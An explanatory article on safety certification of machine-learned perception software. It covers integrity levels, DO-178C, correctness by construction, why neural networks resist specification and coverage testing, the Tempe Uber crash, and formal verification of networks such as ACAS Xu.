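# Why learned software cannot be certified correct by design: mispredictions, confidence values and safety arguments

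## How safety software is certified, and what a learned predictor is

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that move an aircraft's control surfaces or shut down an overheating reactor. Before such a system enters service, a regulator or an independent assessor usually has to certify it, which means accepting evidence that it is safe enough. To produce this evidence for software, engineers write requirements for what the program must do, write code to match, and show by review, testing and occasionally mathematical proof that the code meets them.

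Machine learning breaks the first link in that chain. A learned predictor is a program whose input-output behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers supply examples and a fitting procedure, but nobody writes down the rule that turns a camera image into the answer "pedestrian". Such a program gives wrong answers on some inputs even when it runs exactly as built. Manufacturers still want to use learned predictors because they recognise objects in images far better than hand-written rules do.

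### Risk and integrity levels

A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text for engineering students in Norway, uses the example of a washing machine. The spinning drum and the water are hazards, and the hazardous event occurs when someone opens the door mid-cycle. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by an expert committee in the United States, stresses that no system has zero risk. By its definition, engineers achieve safety when they reduce risk below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given setting. For example, people accept more risk from an aircraft on military service than from the same aircraft carrying passengers.

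Engineers use the tolerable risk to set how reliable each protective function must be. Suppose a plant drifts into a dangerous state once a year, and society will tolerate one accident in 200 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in 200 times it is needed, a failure probability of 0.005.

An integrity level is a grade for such demands. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and Lundteigen gives their numerical ranges:

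| Level | Probability of failure per demand, for a function needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The plant's shutdown function falls in SIL 2. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and operate anything that reliable, but railway signalling depends on it. Car makers use a related scale, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) of ISO 26262.

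Civil aviation sets safety targets according to the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. The targets below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for makers of large aeroplanes. The last column gives the matching grade for software, the design assurance level (DAL).

| Worst effect | Average probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Software level |
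|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| None | no target | E |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the figure comes from a fairly rough calculation. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were about four accidents per million hours of operation worldwide in the 1970s. Safety engineers attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or four per ten million hours, and set a target of less than one per ten million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.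 Dividing the target among them gives one in a billion for each. Both the tenth and the 100 are assumptions. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgment, and it also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, whatever the calculated probability.

These rates suit random hardware faults, such as a relay sticking or a solder joint cracking. Engineers can estimate from field data how often such faults happen, and adding a second relay makes it much less likely that both fail together. A systematic fault is a mistake in the design, such as a wrong requirement or a missing case in the code. All software faults are systematic. A systematic fault is in every copy of the product and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions return, so a backup computer running the same code fails together with the main one.

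The software company itemis holds that nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to systematic faults, while Lundteigen says more cautiously that reliability calculations cannot always include them. In practice, IEC 61508 requires a set of development methods for each safety integrity level (SIL), and these get stricter as the level rises. A developer whose code meets SIL 3 has therefore shown that a certain quality of work went into it, but nobody has measured whether the code fails less than once in ten million hours.

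### Requirements, traces and tests

The top-level requirement for a car's emergency-braking system is that the car shall brake when any further delay would make it too late to stop short of a pedestrian. Leaving aside for now how the system detects pedestrians, how would developers build trust in its software if they followed the rules for aircraft?

Those rules are in DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011. It consists mostly of objectives, and under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) applicants should satisfy every objective for their software's level. Level E has no objectives. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway's NASA study of the standard's unstated reasoning, counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B and 63 at Level C.

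The developers first refine the system requirement into high-level software requirements, which describe how the program interacts with the rest of the car. In this case, the program must command full braking when the measured distance is less than the stopping distance at the current speed. Low-level requirements then specify the formula, units and timing, and programmers write code to match. At each step, reviewers check that the lower layer complies with the one above.

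Traceability is the record that links the layers together. Rapita Systems, a maker of verification tools, explains that it must work in both directions. An assessor must be able to start from any requirement and find the code that implements it. Every line of code must also trace back to a requirement, because code without one adds a function that nobody asked for.

Testers derive their cases from the requirements as well. For the braking software, they would try distances just above and just below the stopping distance, and inputs that should never occur, such as a negative distance from a broken sensor. They cannot try every combination of inputs, because even two 32-bit inputs allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it relies on what it calls development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors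 in requirements, design and implementation.

Since the tests are a sample, developers need some check on how thorough the sample is. Structural coverage is a measure of how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. LDRA's *DO-178C structural coverage analysis* lists three grades, which depend on the software level. Suppose the code brakes if the system is switched on *and* the distance is too short:

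- Statement coverage means that the tests execute every statement. A single test in which the car brakes may be enough.
- Decision coverage means that every decision comes out both ways, so the testers add a case in which the car does not brake.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) means that each condition, by itself, has changed the outcome. That takes three tests: both conditions true, then each of them false in turn.

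Code that no test has reached needs an explanation. Perhaps a test is missing, perhaps a requirement is, or perhaps the code has no business being there. Coverage does not make a program correct, though. Holloway points out that software can implement its requirements perfectly even if its tests skipped some statements; full coverage only gives people better grounds for believing that it does. (For a neural network it gives much weaker grounds.)

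Development under IEC 61508 is similar. Developers work from the specification through architecture and module design to code, then test the modules, the integrated software and the whole system. Engineers draw this sequence as a V. Developers also limit which constructs programmers may use, and at every SIL the standard advises avoiding those that are hard to verify, such as recursion and pointers.

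### A program that arrives with its proof

Even after tests and reviews, a program may contain an error that everyone overlooked. Correctness by construction aims to rule out such errors by having the programmer develop the program together with a proof that it meets its specification. The specification must be precise enough to decide, for every allowed input, whether an output is acceptable.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra showed how to do this by working backwards. The programmer starts with the postcondition, a statement that must be true when the program ends. For any candidate instruction, the programmer then calculates the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees the postcondition afterwards. For an assignment such as *x := E*, the programmer does this by replacing every *x* in the postcondition with *E*.

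The braking rule is simple enough to derive in full. Let *d* be the distance to the pedestrian and *s* the stopping distance. The postcondition is that *brake* is true exactly when *d < s*. The program sets only *brake*, which is either true or false, so there are two candidate instructions.

1. Try *brake := true*. Substitution gives "true exactly when *d < s*", which is the same as *d < s*. The instruction is right in those cases and no others.
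2. Try *brake := false*. Substitution gives *d ≥ s*.
3. Use each result as the condition for its own instruction:

```
if d < s   then  brake := true
if d >= s  then  brake := false
```

Exactly one of these conditions holds for any two numbers, so the program meets its postcondition from every starting state. The calculation that proved this also produced the code.

The stopping distance *s* is still a placeholder. Stepwise refinement means replacing placeholders one at a time with something more concrete and proving that each replacement preserves what the earlier steps established. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the next step is *s := v·t + v²/(2a)*. The division adds a precondition, *a > 0*. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with half a second of reaction time and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², the formula gives 7.5 + 15 = 22.5 metres. The car therefore brakes for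 a pedestrian at 20 metres but not yet for one at 25.

A further step would deal with rounding in computer arithmetic, which might make *s* slightly too small. The developers could round up, but the car would then sometimes brake a little before *d < s*, and the original postcondition would be false. They would have to relax it to require that the car brake whenever *d < s* and never when *d* exceeds *s* by more than, say, a centimetre. Much of the method's value is that it makes developers state such decisions explicitly.

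These proofs show only that the program meets its specification. Suppose the road is wet and the car can decelerate at only 4 m/s², which makes its stopping distance about 35.6 metres. The program still waits until the pedestrian is 22.5 metres away to trigger the brakes, and the car reaches the pedestrian at roughly 10 metres per second. The proof remains valid because the program did what was specified. Holloway points out that correctness and safety are different properties, and that DO-178C connects them by assuming that correct software will not contribute to danger if a separate safety process has already set the right requirements. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) also lists this reliance on an outside safety process among its main observations about the standard.

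Most certified software does not come with a proof of this kind either. RTCA covers formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying programs, in a supplement to DO-178C. In the IEC 61508 table on avoiding design faults in safety systems, formal methods are one of six techniques, including inspections and checklists, from which developers must choose at least one. Even at SIL 4, the table only recommends formal methods. The usual standard is disciplined work from explicit requirements, and proof is optional, so it would be a mistake to judge learned predictors as if all other safety software were proved correct.

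### Software fitted to data

The braking rule took the distance to a pedestrian as given. From here on, the running example is an invented system, simpler than any real product, that estimates this distance from camera images. A neural network receives each image and returns boxes around the people it detects. Other software estimates how far away each person is and passes the distance to the braking rule. The system's operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which it may work and for which its makers offer evidence. Here, those conditions are city streets, speeds up to 60 km/h, and daylight or working street lamps.

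A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a fixed function to the next layer. Before training, the weights are largely arbitrary. The developers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's output is from those marks. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many batches of images.

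According to the National Academies' committee, this process adjusts millions or billions of weights and rarely brings the loss to zero. Even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee correct predictions on new ones, because a network can fit accidental features of the images it trained on. Developers therefore set some labelled images aside as a test set and never use them to adjust the weights. The error rate on the test set is an estimate of the error rate on new images, provided they come from the same sort of source. A test set with hardly any images of children at dusk gives little information about the error rate on such images.

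In the running example, the weights stay fixed once training ends, so the car runs an ordinary program that multiplies and adds. Developers can trace and test the code for that arithmetic in the conventional way. They cannot do the same for the weights, because they have no requirement to explain why a particular weight is 0.0317.

A misprediction is an output that is wrong about the world even though the program ran exactly as built. The network may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat, so the car does not brake, or it may mistake a shadow for a person, so the car brakes hard in front of a lorry. This is not a random hardware fault, because no component has broken. It resembles a systematic fault, because the same image will produce the same error again, but there may be no faulty line of code to correct. For dangers that arise while everything works as intended, car engineers use ISO 21448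 alongside ISO 26262, which focuses on failures.

The committee notes that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of naming the object in a picture, while critical subsystems may need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. It considers this gap essentially impossible to bridge by statistical learning alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts errors per picture and the aviation and SIL 4 targets count failures per hour. A car's camera also captures the same pedestrian many times in a second, which gives the network many chances to detect the pedestrian, though these help less if its misses come in long runs. Still, converting the figures to the same units is unlikely to remove a difference of more than seven orders of magnitude.

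### Two meanings of "confidence"

Along with each box, the network returns a confidence value between 0 and 1, perhaps 0.93, which estimates how likely it is that this particular box contains a pedestrian. The developers might pass a box to the braking rule only if its value exceeds 0.5.

Certification engineers use the word "confidence" in a different sense. The stated purpose of DO-178C is to guide the production of software with "a level of confidence in safety that complies with airworthiness requirements". This kind of confidence, or assurance confidence, is how strongly the evidence justifies belief in a claim about safety. It is a property of an argument, and people have to judge it. Holloway initially sorted the 71 Level A objectives into 21 that belong to the direct argument that the software is correct, 36 that belong to a second argument about how far anyone should trust the first,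 and 14 that supply context.

A network's confidence values do not determine how strong the evidence is that the car is safe. A network might assign 0.99 to every box it draws while its developers have no good reason to think the car is safe. The values might also be around 0.6 in a car with strong evidence of safety, if a radar and a cautious braking rule compensate for uncertain camera detections. And if the network misses a pedestrian completely, it draws no box, so there is no confidence value to inspect.

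## Why a learned predictor cannot be derived from its requirements

The braking rule came with a proof because its requirement was a formula about two numbers, and the program had both numbers. The requirement for the camera network is just as short: detect every pedestrian. Why can't developers derive the network from it in the same way, or at least certify it by the ordinary route of traces and tests? The usual answer is an argument with four premises:

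1. Developers can derive a program only from a complete specification, and "detect every pedestrian" has no complete specification in terms of pixels.
2. Training lowers the average loss on a sample of images, so it guarantees nothing about any particular image.
3. Nobody can trace individual weights to requirements.
4. Structural coverage does not reveal how thoroughly tests have exercised a network.
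5. Therefore, developers can neither construct the network together with a proof of its correctness nor certify it by the ordinary route. Since it can be wrong while running exactly as built, a misprediction need not be a bug.

Serban's *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* gives an early version of this argument. The obstacles it lists include opaque models, an input space too large to test and very little source code to reason about. The missing specification alone rules out a proof of full correctness. Opaque weights and incomplete test coverage also matter because most certified software has no such proof and relies on traces and tests instead.

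### No formula over pixels

The network's input is a grid of numbers, and even a small colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million of them. A complete specification would have to be a formula that determines which grids show a pedestrian, and where. Nobody knows how to write one. Such a formula would itself be a pedestrian detector, so there would be little reason to train a network.

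The English sentence is incomplete too. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or how well hidden the person may be, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. Is a woman pushing a bicycle a pedestrian? Developers can settle such questions one at a time, but Burton thinks a complete specification of correct outputs is feasible only for the most trivial applications of machine learning. Burton therefore writes the requirement as a contract:

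```
for every input i:   if A(i) then G(i, M(i))
```

*A* is the set of assumptions, for example that the street is lit and that any pedestrian is within 40 metres and at least half visible. *M(i)* is the system's output, and *G* is the guarantee, for example that a box surrounds every such pedestrian. Testers can apply this contract to an image in which someone has already marked the pedestrians. For a new image, they would first have to know whether a pedestrian was there, which is what the network is supposed to detect.

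Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, run into the same obstacle when they extend Dijkstra's weakest preconditions to perception. They start from a set *S* of safe traffic situations and calculate which outputs of the perception software would let the controller keep the car within *S*. Those outputs become the postcondition for perception:

```
for every x in S:   perception(x) is in wp(controller)(S)
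```

If the developers in the running example add a margin of 2 metres to the stopping distance, the perception software may overestimate the distance to a pedestrian by up to 2 metres and the car will still brake in time. But as Rueß and Burton note, the precondition is about the environment and the postcondition is about the car's internal model of its surroundings. Neither is defined in terms of pixels. The developers know what they need from the network, but they have no formula for calculating its weights.

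Rueß and Burton define a *semantic gap* as a discrepancy between a system's intended and specified functions. They attribute such gaps to unpredictable surroundings, the system's complexity, and the transfer to the system of decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgment. Machine learning uses labelled data in place of the missing specification. A million labelled images specify the desired output for a million inputs, but the number of possible 1,000-by-600 images has more than four million digits.

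### What training minimises

Let *xᵢ* be the *i*-th training image, *yᵢ* the marks that people made on it, *f(xᵢ, w)* the network's output with weights *w*, and *L* the loss. With *n* training images, the training algorithm looks for weights that make this average small:

```
R(w) = (1/n) · [ L(f(x₁, w), y₁) + ... + L(f(xₙ, w), yₙ) ]
```

The formula includes only the images in the sample. Within the sample, small losses on many images can offset a large loss on one. Suppose the network misses 100 of 100,000 pedestrians. Its miss rate is 0.1 percent whether those 100 are scattered at random or are all the wheelchair users in the data. Developers who look only at the average cannot distinguish the two cases.

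Training is also a heuristic search. Rueß and Burton warn that it may settle on weights that are not the best available, and that the finished network may be wrong even on images from its own training set. A network that is correct on one image may also be wrong on a similar one. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving platform with two versions of the same road scene. The network correctly steered left for the original but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

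Developers can design a network so that some properties hold whatever its weights are. For example, they can ensure that every confidence value lies between 0 and 1. Rueß and Burton also describe research on adding logical constraints to the loss, or building them into the network so that it satisfies them on unseen inputs. All these methods need a constraint that someone can write down, and nobody can write one that defines when a pedestrian is present.

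Some errors would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. Suppose the camera records a dark blur 60 metres away. Of all the scenes that could produce exactly this image, 70 percent contain a pedestrian and 30 percent contain a bush. The network has to give the same answer every time it receives the image. "Pedestrian" is the best answer, and it is wrong 30 percent of the time. If *p(x)* is the probability that a pedestrian is present given image *x*, then the lowest possible error rate on this yes-or-no question is

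```
average over images x of:   min( p(x), 1 − p(x) )
```

This is called irreducible error. Ambiguous labels cause it too. If half the annotators mark a person sitting on a parked motorcycle as a pedestrian and half don't, any output will disagree with some of the labels. Developers can resolve the ambiguity by agreeing on a labelling rule, but they have to deal with the blur by giving the predictor more information, such as several successive frames or a radar signal.

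### Tracing the weights

For a network, the nearest equivalent of a conventional trace would link a requirement such as "detect children at dusk" to the training images of children at dusk, and link those images to the changes they made to the weights. But each batch of images can shift nearly every weight, so the record would link nearly every weight to nearly every requirement, and an assessor could not use it to determine which weights implement which requirement.

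Pei and colleagues write that developers influence a network's rules only indirectly, through the data, the input features and the architecture, and mostly do not know what rules result. Developers can remove a requirement from a conventional program by finding and deleting its code, but to stop a network from mistaking pictures on road signs for people, they have to retrain it, which may change how it responds to actual people. They also cannot read the weights to check for functions that nobody asked for. Researchers can construct explanations of a network's outputs afterwards, but Serban objects that such an explanation is not the decision rule the network uses.

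Developers can still trace each requirement to a set of training images and a set of tests, and an assessor can ask to see, for example, the images of children at dusk. The only step developers cannot trace is the one from the data to the weights.

### What became of coverage

Structural coverage identifies code that no test has reached, but a typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single test leaves hardly any code unreached. Pei and colleagues found that a single randomly chosen input executed 100 percent of the code in most of the systems they tested.

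DeepXplore proposed neuron coverage as an alternative to code coverage. A neuron computes one of the weighted sums in a layer and passes on the result. It counts as covered if some test drives its output above a chosen threshold. A single input that executed all the code covered less than 10 percent of the neurons. The DeepXplore tool altered images to activate more neurons and to make several networks built for the same task disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. It found thousands of wrong outputs in 15 networks.

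Researchers then devised finer measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) covers a family of them, including an adaptation of modified condition/decision coverage. One measure divides the range of each neuron's output into sections and counts how many of those sections the tests reach.

High coverage has proved poor evidence of good testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can be enough for nearly 100 percent neuron coverage, and that networks still showed wrong behaviour beyond that point. Finer measures divide the space into smaller parts, but preliminary experiments in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found that natural images occupied very little of that space, while adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause an error, were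 spread all through it. The paper concludes that earlier tools probably found so many errors because they were searching for adversarial examples, and that high coverage had little to do with it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how researchers generated tests for coverage and retrained networks on them, which increased coverage without a corresponding improvement in the networks' quality.

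*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) accepted much of this criticism and proposed a new measure, Neural Coverage, based on how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons spread and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

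Yuan and colleagues suggested counting only tests that raise the value. With that rule, the result depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 if the small outputs come first and 100 if the large ones do. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the measure by up to 10.42 percent. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

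Kim and colleagues attribute the difficulty to networks having no natural discrete units comparable to statements and branches. Researchers can create units by setting thresholds, but they have to choose where to set them. Kim and colleagues leave open whether somebody will find a better continuous measure. The premise about coverage is therefore well supported for the measures people have tried, but it is less secure than the premise about specifications.

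Testers can also measure coverage of the operating domain, by listing features such as rain, darkness and a partly hidden pedestrian and testing every combination. With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Rueß and Burton consider testing them all impractical for many interesting domains, though they mention approximations that reduce the work. Developers would also have to think of the right features.

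### Errors without a bug

Burton distinguishes malfunctions from functional insufficiencies, which are limits in the performance of a trained model. An insufficiency can go unnoticed until a triggering condition in the input exposes it. For example, the training data may contain nobody carrying a large umbrella. On a rainy evening the network misses such a person, and the car fails to brake unless a later processing step compensates.

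Some mispredictions are caused by ordinary bugs. If a programmer swapped the red and blue channels when loading images, someone can find the faulty line and correct it. The missing umbrellas are not a coding error, although the developers could have collected better data. With the blur at 60 metres, there may be nothing to correct in the code or the data. Kim and colleagues note that researchers use "fault" for many things, including coding errors, badly chosen training settings, mispredictions and adversarial examples. This makes it easy to count every wrong output as a defect that somebody should have removed.

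### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip.

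| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
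| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever its classification of her changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane as a vehicle or bicycle would. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put her in front of the car, although she was walking steadily towards its lane. The software also had no built-in assumption that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured velocity only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

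By the time the system recognised the emergency, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than 7 m/s², the system's limit. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the system to delay braking for one second in such cases. If a collision was still unavoidable after that, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The operator was supposed to intervene, but she was looking down and streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

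The changing classifications are a good example of wrong outputs without a malfunction, but the NTSB's timeline does not show which steps used learned predictors. The other two problems were design decisions. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered jaywalking, so an ordinary review of requirements could have caught the omission. The semantic gap here was in a part of the system that engineers could describe and change. Uber later changed the software to allow for jaywalking and to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The NTSB reports that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

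Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and the braking system avoided hitting her in 17. The crash is therefore weak evidence that learning was the decisive problem.

### Is the task to blame?

The difficulty described here may come from the task rather than from machine learning. Programmers writing a pedestrian detector by hand would have no specification over pixels either. They would face the same blurred images, and their program would probably make more mistakes than the network. Rueß and Burton support part of this objection. They separate safety problems that come from the difficulty of the task from those that come from a particular AI technique, and they put specifying a function for an unpredictable environment in the first group.

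The objection is right about the missing specification and irreducible error. Both come from asking a program to recognise things in an open world, however its developers built it. But reviewers can find mistakes in a hand-written program by reading it. If a hand-written detector has a rule that ignores shapes less than a metre tall, a reviewer can see that the rule excludes small children and have it removed. The Tempe investigators could do the same with the rule that discarded an object's history. In a network, the same mistake might be spread over thousands of weights, and testers would learn about it only if they happened to try enough images of small children.

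Still, this advantage is in finding errors and doesn't show that the hand-written detector is safer. A thousand traceable, reviewed rules might miss far more pedestrians than the network does. Rueß and Burton also observe that people use AI mainly where they cannot fully know the operating context in advance. In practice, then, learned programs are usually used for difficult tasks.

### Conventional software has few proofs either

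A second objection is that the argument compares real networks with ideal software, since most certified software has no proof either. Burton says that most forms of safety assurance inherently infer safety from evidence by induction. Rueß and Burton cite a NASA study of software that controlled a vehicle's acceleration. The study found possible race conditions, in which a result depends on the accidental timing of parallel processes, and concluded that the software was "untestable". If society accepts conventional software on incomplete evidence, the objection goes, it has no reason to ask for more from a network.

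It shouldn't require a proof of the whole network. A tester can infer more from each test of the braking program than from each test of a network. The braking program compares *d* with *s*. If it behaves correctly at 22.4 and 22.6 metres when *s* is 22.5, a tester who has read the code has good reason to expect correct behaviour at 10 metres and at 40, because the same comparison decides all these cases. Nobody has a comparable reason for a network, which can handle one input correctly and fail on a very similar one, as in the darker road scene. An assessor may also think it possible that a small conventional program contains no faults, while a pedestrian detector has usually made errors on its own test set.

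This advantage shrinks as conventional software gets worse. When a program's outcome depends on accidental timing, passing a test is weak evidence that it would pass even the same test again. Some conventional programs in service surely support less reliable inferences than a small, well-studied network does.

### Networks that imitate a known function

The objection that does most to limit the argument is that some learned predictors have a complete specification. Suppose developers train a network to reproduce the stopping-distance formula, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s². They can require its output *f(v)* to satisfy

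```
| f(v) − (0.5·v + v²/15) | ≤ 0.1 metres,   for every speed v from 0 to 16.7 m/s
```

The network has one input, and the right answer is known for every value. Training does not guarantee that the network meets this requirement, and the weights are no easier to trace. But after training, analysts can compare the network with the formula and calculate how much its output can change between neighbouring speeds. Researchers have done related work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which networks imitate a large table of manoeuvres. Any mistake in the formula or the table remains, just as the braking program was wrong on a wet road.

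The argument's conclusion thus has to distinguish between deriving a program from its specification and checking the finished program against it:

| Program | Complete specification? | Can developers derive the program from it? | Can they check the finished program against it? | Can they trace its parts to written decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written braking rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
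| Network imitating the stopping-distance formula | Yes | Not by ordinary training | Yes, if it is small enough | No |
| Hand-written pedestrian detector | No | No | Only against partial requirements | Yes |
| Network detecting pedestrians | No | No | Only against partial requirements | No |

### Where the argument holds

The full argument applies to programs like the one in the last row, which learn their behaviour from training and must make correct predictions about an open world from raw sensor data. Developers cannot derive such a program from its requirement or prove that it is correct on every input, and conventional traces and coverage measures do not make up for this. The argument does not rule out proofs of narrower properties, such as stability under small changes to an image, and it does not show that a car containing the network must be unsafe.

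It also leaves room for statistical claims. Burton gives a weaker version of the contract that tolerates some mispredictions:

```
probability that G(i, M(i)) holds, given that A(i) holds  ≥  AC
```

*AC* is the acceptance criterion, the lowest probability that counts as acceptably safe. The inputs have to occur as often as they do in the operating domain, but Burton points out that nobody can know those frequencies perfectly for a system as complex as an automated car. Any failure rate that developers measure therefore approximates the rate on the road.

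## What can be proved about a trained network

With its weights fixed, a trained network is an ordinary mathematical function, so analysts can try to prove things about it even though nobody derived it from a specification. They still need a property that someone can write down, which "detect every pedestrian" is not. A property in this sense consists of an input region *X* and an output condition *C*:

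```
for every input x in X:   f(x) satisfies C
```

For the network that imitates the stopping-distance formula, *X* is the range of speeds from 0 to 16.7 m/s, and *C* is an error of at most 0.1 metres. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property or find a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. It often runs out of time before doing either.

### Pushing ranges through a network

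A region usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one, so interval propagation calculates with whole ranges instead. Suppose a neuron computes relu(2a − b), where relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let a lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3.

1. 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. 2a − b is smallest when 2a is smallest and *b* is largest, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is largest at 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
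3. Both values are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged.

The output therefore lies in [0.5, 1.1] for every permitted pair of inputs. A verifier can use this range as the input to the next layer and continue to the end of the network.

The resulting ranges are always valid but often too wide. Let *a* again lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and consider this small network:

```
p = relu(a − 0.5)      q = relu(2a − 1)      y = p − q
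```

Suppose the property is that *y* stays below 0.02. Interval propagation bounds *p* between 0 and 0.1 and *q* between 0 and 0.2, so *y* might be as high as 0.1. That value requires *p* to be at its maximum while *q* is at its minimum. Interval propagation allows this combination because it does not track that *p* and *q* both depend on the same *a*. In fact, *q* is always twice *p*, so *y* never exceeds 0.

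### Exact answers

Each relu neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once a verifier fixes which of these each neuron does, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can check the property quickly. In the small network, both neurons output zero when *a* is at most 0.5, so *y* = 0. Above 0.5, both pass their inputs on, so *y* = 0.5 − *a*, which is negative. The property holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

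A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding such properties is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a method that was fast on every network would also provide a fast way to solve every problem in a large class for which nobody knows one.

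One problem in that class is 3-SAT. It asks whether someone can set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause holds, where a typical clause is "*x* or not *y* or *z*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron can evaluate this clause:

```
1 − relu( 1 − x − (1 − y) − z )
```

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. Extra neurons rule out in-between values such as 0.5. If the property is "at least one clause fails", a counterexample makes every clause true and so solves the puzzle.

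NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual networks are easier. Verifiers usually begin with cheap bounds and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose, a method called branch-and-bound. The bounds come from linear relaxation, which encloses each relu between two straight lines. With z = a − 0.5, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the lines give

```
p ≤ 0.5z + 0.05      q ≥ 0.5z      so   y ≤ 0.05
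```

This bound is better than the 0.1 from intervals because *z* cancels, but it is still not below 0.02. The verifier then splits at *z* = 0, and the relaxation is exact on each side. One split is enough to decide the property here. In a larger network, a verifier that finds good bounds early can skip nearly all of the 2ⁿ cases.

### ACAS Xu

*Reluplex* describes a verifier of the same name, which was tested mainly on the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The system has 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for possible turn advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

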